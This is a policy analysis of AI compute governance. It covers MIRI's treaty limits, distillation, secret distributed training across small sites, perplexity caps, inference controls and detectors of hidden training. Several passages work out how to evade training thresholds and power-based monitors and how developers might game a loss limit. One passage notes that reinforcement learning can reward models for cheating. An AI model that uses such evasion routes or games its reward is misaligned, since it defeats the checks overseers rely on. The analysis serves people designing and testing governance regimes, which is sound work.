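The pre-training limit is less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. The research rules protect that limit, because if someone found a way to train ten times as efficiently, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 10^25 today. The treaty's technical body would also track AI development and could adjust the thresholds. Governments would look for violations by monitoring registered clusters, inspecting suspected sites, and using whistleblowers and financial intelligence.

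The rules limit training but not the use of finished models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using these, but think governments can prevent large modifications, which the post-training limit is meant to do. The treaty would therefore make training compute very scarce while leaving inference plentiful, a combination that chip controls on China have not clearly produced.

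### What fits under the limits

Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own without registering, do about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. At that rate, the adaptations described earlier would take the following times:

| Job | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the treaty | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model | 1.3 × 10^19 | Allowed, no monitoring | 34 minutes |
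| Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 1.5 × 10^21 | Allowed, no monitoring | 3 days |
| K2 Think's added training | 1.3 × 10^22 | Allowed, with monitoring | At least 24 days |
| Composer 2's added training | 8.6 × 10^24 | Banned | 43 years |

These times are cautious, since a skilled developer might train faster. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in around a week, compared with 18 days at the speed assumed here. That would require using 8-bit numbers and reaching about half of the chips' peak speed.

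The distillation run uses less than a sixth of the compute that would trigger monitoring. The same 16 chips have enough memory to hold R1 and could generate the training answers in another two to nine days, depending on how many answers the developer threw away. The whole project would take less than two weeks on unregistered hardware.

The limits also allow reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took roughly 8 × 10^21 FLOP, so a developer could do about twelve times as much before reaching the post-training limit. DeepSeek's run made V3 far better at mathematics, so the treaty would allow very large improvements to an existing model. The hardware rule is stricter than the FLOP limit here, because reinforcement learning uses chips so inefficiently. DeepSeek's run took 101,000 chip hours, which would take about nine months on 16 chips. The run would be much quicker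 on a registered cluster, and legal unless the research restrictions covered it.

The treaty can still serve its main purpose despite this gap. A student model rarely gets far beyond its teacher and its base model, and DeepSeek's best students scored below R1 on every benchmark it reported. If nobody can train a better teacher or a better base, distillation spreads existing abilities to more people but doesn't lead to superintelligence. This does little to address concerns about misuse, because the attack in the table's first row requires no new abilities at the frontier.

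The ceiling also depends on when the treaty takes effect. If governments had signed it in mid-2025, the best open-weight teachers would have been models like R1. If they signed it now, the teachers would include GLM-5.3, which can complete some multi-stage cyberattacks, and no later rule could recall those weights. The treaty would also make it hard to replace them with safer models. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 3.5 times the permitted compute, so nobody could legally repeat the run on filtered data.

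The ceiling may not hold, mainly because a developer could improve a model without a teacher by repeatedly training it on the results of extra inference, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The post-training limit would restrict this for language models, but it allows twelve times as much training as R1-Zero had, which leaves room for several rounds.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) proposes counting the compute used to train a teacher model towards the total for any student distilled from it. It would also limit training to 10^27 FLOP and inference to 10^20 FLOP per second. The inference limit is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, so it would restrict the largest services but not a person with ten hard questions. If the MIRI treaty counted teachers in the same way, anyone who distilled a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would break it, however small the student, though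 inspectors would still have to detect a three-day run on 16 chips.

### Secret training at many small sites

A developer trying to surpass existing models would have to pre-train a new one in secret. A single unregistered site is too small for this, because sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic for two years would reach about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the treaty's limit. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study for MIRI itself, Rahman (2026) examines what happens if the developer links several such sites over the internet.

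Ordinary training exchanges results between chips after every step, which requires connections thousands of times faster than home broadband. A family of methods called DiLoCo needs much less communication:

1. Each site, or small group of sites, trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps.
2. It compresses the resulting changes to the weights, by a factor of 150 in Rahman's model, and sends them to the others.
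3. The software averages the changes, and every copy continues from the result.

The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. Rahman built a simulator that multiplies the raw compute by an efficiency factor η, which falls as the number of copies grows. A second factor, χ, accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal. Each simulated site has a 100-megabit connection and at most the computing power of 16 H100s.

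For example, 34 sites with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips each could do about 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP in 740 days. Multiplying by η = 0.37 shows that this is equivalent to about 10^25 FLOP in a normal data centre. Multiplying again by χ = 0.625 shows that an efficient developer could train an equally good model with only 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Limit to exceed | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficient training that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
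|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a determined developer could evade all of these thresholds. The table supports that for the first two. To evade the third, the developer would have to hide about 75,000 H100s across thousands of sites, and the resulting model would be worth only a fifth of the nominal compute. Rahman considers the quality adjustment too pessimistic for models trained moderately longer than is ideal, but the largest run uses about 50 times the ideal amount of data.

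The 740 days come from an estimate of how long a training run is worth continuing. If chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a developer who waits and starts later with better resources will overtake one who started early. The longest sensible run is:

T = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in investment)

At today's growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty hardware would improve by 6% a year and software by 50%, while investment would grow by 3%, which raises the limit to two years. By slowing progress, the treaty would make slow, secret training runs more worthwhile.

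Long runs also give whistleblowers and inspectors more time. Rahman says the conclusions would hold if runs were limited to six months, but the cheapest setup in the table would then reach only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer would need at least three times as much hardware to exceed the treaty's limit, and a company could still afford that.

The simulator extrapolates its efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, while its largest simulated run has over 2,000 copies. The biggest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty's limit. It went somewhat better than the simulator predicted, which makes the two-site result fairly believable. The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of good training text, which matters most for the largest runs.

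Slower internet connections would make evasion far more expensive. At 10 megabits per second, the hardware for 10^25 FLOP would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But governments could hardly slow every broadband connection, and the traffic is small enough to disguise as ordinary use. Rahman prefers chip registries, whistleblower programmes and changing the treaty's registration rule to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Under the current rule, fifty of Nvidia's older A100s count as slightly less than 16 H100s, but they have three times the memory and so can train a larger model.

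Someone who wants abilities that existing models already have would adapt one of those models, for instance by distillation, rather than pre-train in secret. DeepSeek-V3 is free to download, while the simulated hardware for a training run of its size costs $6.3 million. Only someone who wants to surpass the best models has a reason to train in secret, and that requires the most hardware and the most people who might talk. The treaty is therefore weakest against adaptation and considerably stronger against secret training of more capable models, the danger it mainly addresses. Its protection against secret training weakens as algorithms improve. At Rahman's rate of 50% a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would match one of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP today.

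The post-training limit is easier to break than the pre-training one. A single unregistered site could do more than 10^23 FLOP of ordinary fine-tuning in three to six months without connecting to other sites.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

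The suggested measure comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(average of log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next

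A lower log-perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a log-perplexity of 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal under which developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

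A developer that discovers a more efficient algorithm can train a better model without using more FLOP. This gets around a limit on compute but not one on perplexity, because the better model will have a lower perplexity. A developer also can't evade the perplexity limit by spreading its chips over many sites, provided that someone tests the model.

The limit would apply soon if developers adopted it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. At the new rate, OpenAI would cross the range from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the old rate.

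Average log-perplexity per token is not directly comparable across companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16. If one treats the word as two tokens and the other as four, their average log-perplexities are 1.39 and 0.69, although they predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a limit than they are. Measuring log-perplexity per character would remove this difference.

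The proposal is also voluntary and leaves the limits to be agreed later. In a commentary, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their general ability at 127 and 142.5. The report also says that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

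Kaplan also thinks developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text that includes one, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

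Kaplan's third objection is that if developers agree to limit only pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. A badly designed task can reward cheating, as Cursor found with Composer. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

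There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can replace some pre-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted their scores on a general index of capabilities to this equation:

score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c measures how much models improved over time at the same perplexity. It was 6.9 points a year, or 52% (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained overall. If the result applied to the leading developers, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most.

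This result may not apply to developers under a limit, as Ivanov acknowledges. None of these developers faced one, and a developer that did would probably put more into reinforcement learning and get more from it. On the other hand, the release date captures everything else that changed, including the stronger closed models that open-weight developers could distil from. If a limit held back those closed models, progress at fixed perplexity might slow too.

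OpenAI's history suggests that developers turn to reinforcement learning even when no limit pushes them to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all the progress between them to post-training and reasoning. A change in how the models divide text may hide some improvement in pre-training. Even so, this favours the view that developers adopt a method because it works. A limit might still shift their effort now, because pre-training is improving quickly again at OpenAI and the company would give up more by stopping it.

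Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even more capable AI. They still support a perplexity limit, because some slowdown is better than none and developers could add further limits later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pre-training methods without using them, and that capabilities could jump if a company then broke the agreement or a rival stole the methods. They would therefore also limit research on pre-training algorithms, much as the treaty does.

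Kaplan's prediction is a strong objection to limiting perplexity alone, but not to limiting pre-training as part of a wider agreement. The MIRI treaty already covers both pre-training and post-training, although its post-training limit is loose enough to allow another R1. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网. Measuring finished models would also detect abilities that a student model gained through distillation, which its base model's perplexity doesn't measure because the student learned them later. But the companies discussing these limits train their own base models, and most developers who distil or adapt other people's models are not part of the discussion.

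## Controls on running models

Caps on training don't affect models that people have already downloaded, so a government worried about those models could regulate how people run them instead. Cloud companies already count tokens, check accounts and filter answers for commercial reasons, so many of the tools for this already exist. Such controls work best on customers of large services and worst on people who run a model on their own chips.

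### What providers can already do

Ansari sorted proposals for governing inference into 20 mechanisms and rated how close each is to being usable. The ratings are based mainly on academic papers and on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division documented about their services in May 2026.

| Class | Usable now | Not yet usable |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (6) | Counting tokens, counting hidden reasoning, recording the region that served a request, identifying accounts | Classifying work by which parts of a model it activates, measuring energy per request |
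| Verification (7) | Signing an agent's tool calls, reporting test results, logging sources, showing the model's reasoning | Running models in sealed hardware that proves what it ran, mathematical proofs of each answer, certificates for each answer |
| Enforcement (7) | Access licences, output filters, regional limits, rate limits, permissions for agents' actions, isolated environments for tools, shutting off access | None |

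Ansari counts 15 of the 20 mechanisms as usable now, meaning that a major company already runs the underlying technology. This is a low standard. Reports of test results meet it, even though companies write them about their own models and nobody outside can confirm them. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one step on the other two.

Ansari also asked whom each mechanism would stop. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because such a state doesn't need the platforms that apply the controls. Ansari still gives rate limits partial credit against such a state, which seems generous, since the limits don't apply to a state using its own servers. Fine-tuning defeats controls that depend on the model's own behaviour,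 but a separate filter or closing the user's account still works if someone other than the user controls the platform.

### Telling training from inference

A rule that restricts training but allows inference needs inspectors who can tell the two apart, preferably without reading anyone's data. The traffic between groups of chips is one clue. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated it for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, running on groups of 128 H100s:

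- **Training:** Each group exchanges corrections for every parameter, about 812 gigabytes, every 6.2 seconds. That is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
- **Inference:** Each group reads about 40,000 tokens per second at 17 bits per token, or 85 kilobytes per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference. Methods such as DiLoCo narrow the gap by exchanging less data less often. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, which still leaves training with about 150 times as much. They suggest equipment that physically limits each group's outside connection to 1 megabit per second, a hundredth of the speed Rahman assumed for secret training sites. Loading the Llama model at that speed would take 75 days, so a switch would have to restore the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit might also block services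 that generate images or video.

Memory use and duration are weaker signs of training. Training stores corrections and other working data alongside the weights, and a large run occupies its chips for weeks. But long conversations also fill memory, and a popular chatbot runs continuously. Duration is more useful for adding up a customer's total compute use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's earlier taxonomy, describes a proposal for cloud providers to count each customer's chip hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold.

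Power use is more revealing, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference and regularly pauses to update the weights. The earlier taxonomy cited a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip activity, but found no systematic tests against operators who try to hide training. Three studies have since run such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to detect hidden training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall and averaged 95.2% on unfamiliar disguises. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the people disguising the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

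In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They caught three of four unfamiliar disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a weight update.

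Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the monitor only on permitted work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

These results show that hiding training is harder than it sounds, at least on one chip. Both probe studies used a single H200, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Chip readings pass through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-resistant hardware. A probe avoids that problem but requires access to the building. Kimpson's monitor can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work.

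### Where the signal blurs

None of the three studies describes a test on reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. Gholipour and colleagues point out that developers generate a model's attempts at training tasks with the same software that serves customers. Unlike customer requests, the tasks arrive in batches and recur, and the weights change between batches. But an inspector who can't see the software would notice little except the arrival of new weights. Even that is harder to notice if developers send only the weights that changed, as Cursor did. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) estimates that this cuts the traffic about 100-fold.

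Developers also run the two kinds of work on separate chips. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster with a small group of chips for updating the weights and a larger group for generating attempts. *AuroraRL* (2026) spreads the generating chips over distant sites. An inspector who classified each chip separately would probably find the training chips but badly underestimate the size of the project. If generation took 90% of the 101,000 chip hours that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, only about 10,000 hours would have looked like training.

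Limits on traffic between groups of chips would not stop reinforcement learning that fits inside one group. A group of 128 chips could do R1-Zero's share in 33 days, if it had enough memory.

Generating synthetic training data is even harder to detect, because it is physically identical to generating text for a customer. DeepSeek used 4.3 billion tokens for the student models trained on R1's output. At 17 bits per token, that text would pass through Scher and Thiergart's 1-megabit-per-second connection in about 20 hours. They acknowledge that their limits would be much less effective if developers came to spend most of their compute on generating data. An inspector would then have to find the later, much smaller training run or ask what the text was for.

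### The life of one downloaded model

Suppose someone downloads Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to break into companies' networks. Several organisations could hinder the attacker, but most can act at only one stage.

Z.AI, the publisher, has the most influence before release. It can filter the training data, test the model and delay publication, which it did for two weeks. After release, it can do little more than change the licence for future versions or warn people about a danger.

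The hosting site can remove a model or restrict who downloads it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The site's policy forbids models meant for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for "offensive" cyber operations, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

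The site seems to have judged the model more by its advertising than by its abilities, and uploaders can get around such a check by writing a blander description. The problem extends beyond hacking. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% had any moderation.

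Removing these models would hinder some legitimate work. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for stripping safeguards, told Stokel-Walker's publication that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert, considers free release risky but agrees that unrestricted models help defenders investigate weaknesses. A hosting site could keep most of that benefit by giving such models only to vetted researchers. This restriction would stop casual users, but not someone able to strip the safeguards from an ordinary copy.

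If the attacker rents chips, the cloud provider can check who they are. Google's cloud service already requires customers to complete a separate consent process before using certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as Ansari describes. But that check depends on Google offering the model. If a customer rents bare chips and loads GLM-5.3 onto them, the provider sees only the account, the payment and how heavily the chips are used. The November 2026 chip rule makes suppliers investigate who owns their larger customers, but someone planning a few attacks needs far fewer chips than the rule's threshold. A customer rejected by one provider can also try another, or split the work between several.

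An attacker who owns the chips avoids these checks. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up 160 gigabytes, which would fit on two H200s or six of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards. The only remaining technical control would be inside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks that stop a chip from working once it has used up a licensed amount of computing. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. Such designs still need research, according to the taxonomy, which cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had them. Chips already in use would still work without a licence.

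A company that offers GLM-5.3 to its own customers has more control than the publisher does. It can filter requests and answers, limit how much each customer uses, require approval for risky actions and close accounts. The quality of these measures varies. Ansari found that the four large providers all offer output filters but build them very differently, so a law that only required a filter would guarantee little.

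Businesses that an attacker targets or buys from can act even if everyone else has failed. A bank can fix known flaws in its software, separate its most important systems and require a second person to approve large payments. A company that makes DNA to order can check what a customer is ordering. These defences work whichever model the attacker uses and wherever it runs, and they also work against attackers who don't use AI. But businesses have to pay for them in advance, and a small company may not have the money or staff. Some harms, such as the humiliation caused by a fake nude image, can't be blocked by the target, so the hosting site and the services that spread such images matter more.

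### Privacy, volume and power

The methods that best protect privacy reveal the least about misuse. A power probe doesn't read conversations, so it can't show what they are about. Scher and Thiergart note that a model answering questions about sports looks much the same from outside as one answering questions about cybersecurity. Finding an attacker requires a person or software to read the requests. Ansari considers this legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. Reading requests would also affect customers with good reasons for secrecy. OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse but lets approved customers opt out. A law requiring records would remove that option.

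Monitoring physical signals has a different problem, which is that the volume of ordinary use would produce many false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. Inspectors looking for a huge training run could ignore isolated alarms, because thousands of chips would behave alike, but they couldn't ignore them when looking for someone fine-tuning a model on 16 chips.

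Controls on inference would also give a few companies more power. Google sells its own models and rents chips to companies that run competing ones, so it would be policing its rivals' customers. Nvidia, which already dominates AI chips, has announced it is buying Hugging Face. Public rules and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but a small developer could still lose its business while waiting for a decision. On the other hand, few countries host large training runs, and Ansari points out that much of the world can influence AI only where people use it. Without controls on inference, those countries would depend on what the US, China and the EU decide about training.

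### Which misuse needs a lot of inference

A rough calculation with illustrative workloads shows which kinds of misuse are large enough that a cloud provider or inspector might notice them. It assumes a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and chips that sustain 10^14 FLOP per second, so each chip processes about 135 million tokens a day.

| Misuse | Tokens | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
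| Writing 100,000 propaganda posts | 5 million | 1 for under an hour |
| 100 attempts at a network attack | 10 billion | 16 for five days |
| Daily conversations with a million fraud victims | 20 billion a day | 150 continuously |
| Reading the messages of 100 million people | 200 billion a day | 1,500 continuously |
| Searching a million programs for flaws | 50 trillion | 1,000 for a year |

The inference behind the posts and the network attacks would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. It would fit on the 16 H100s that anyone could own without registering under MIRI's proposed treaty, which is much stricter than any existing law. Planning a single biological attack would probably be just as hard to detect, because the attacker needs only a laboratory and a few good answers from the model. Limits on inference can't do much about these cases, so preventing them depends on what the publisher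 left out of the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

Whoever rents out the chips would see the larger operations but might not recognise them. A fraud operation on 150 chips looks like a medium-sized chatbot company, and its owners could divide it among ten providers with 15 chips each. Identity checks and shared records would help more than power readings. Reading a whole country's messages would be harder to disguise, but it would most likely be done by a government with its own data centre, and Ansari found no adequate control for that case.

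The dividing line will also move. If the number of chips needed falls at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the cost of a fixed level of capability, the fraud operation will need only 15 to 30 chips in a year's time.
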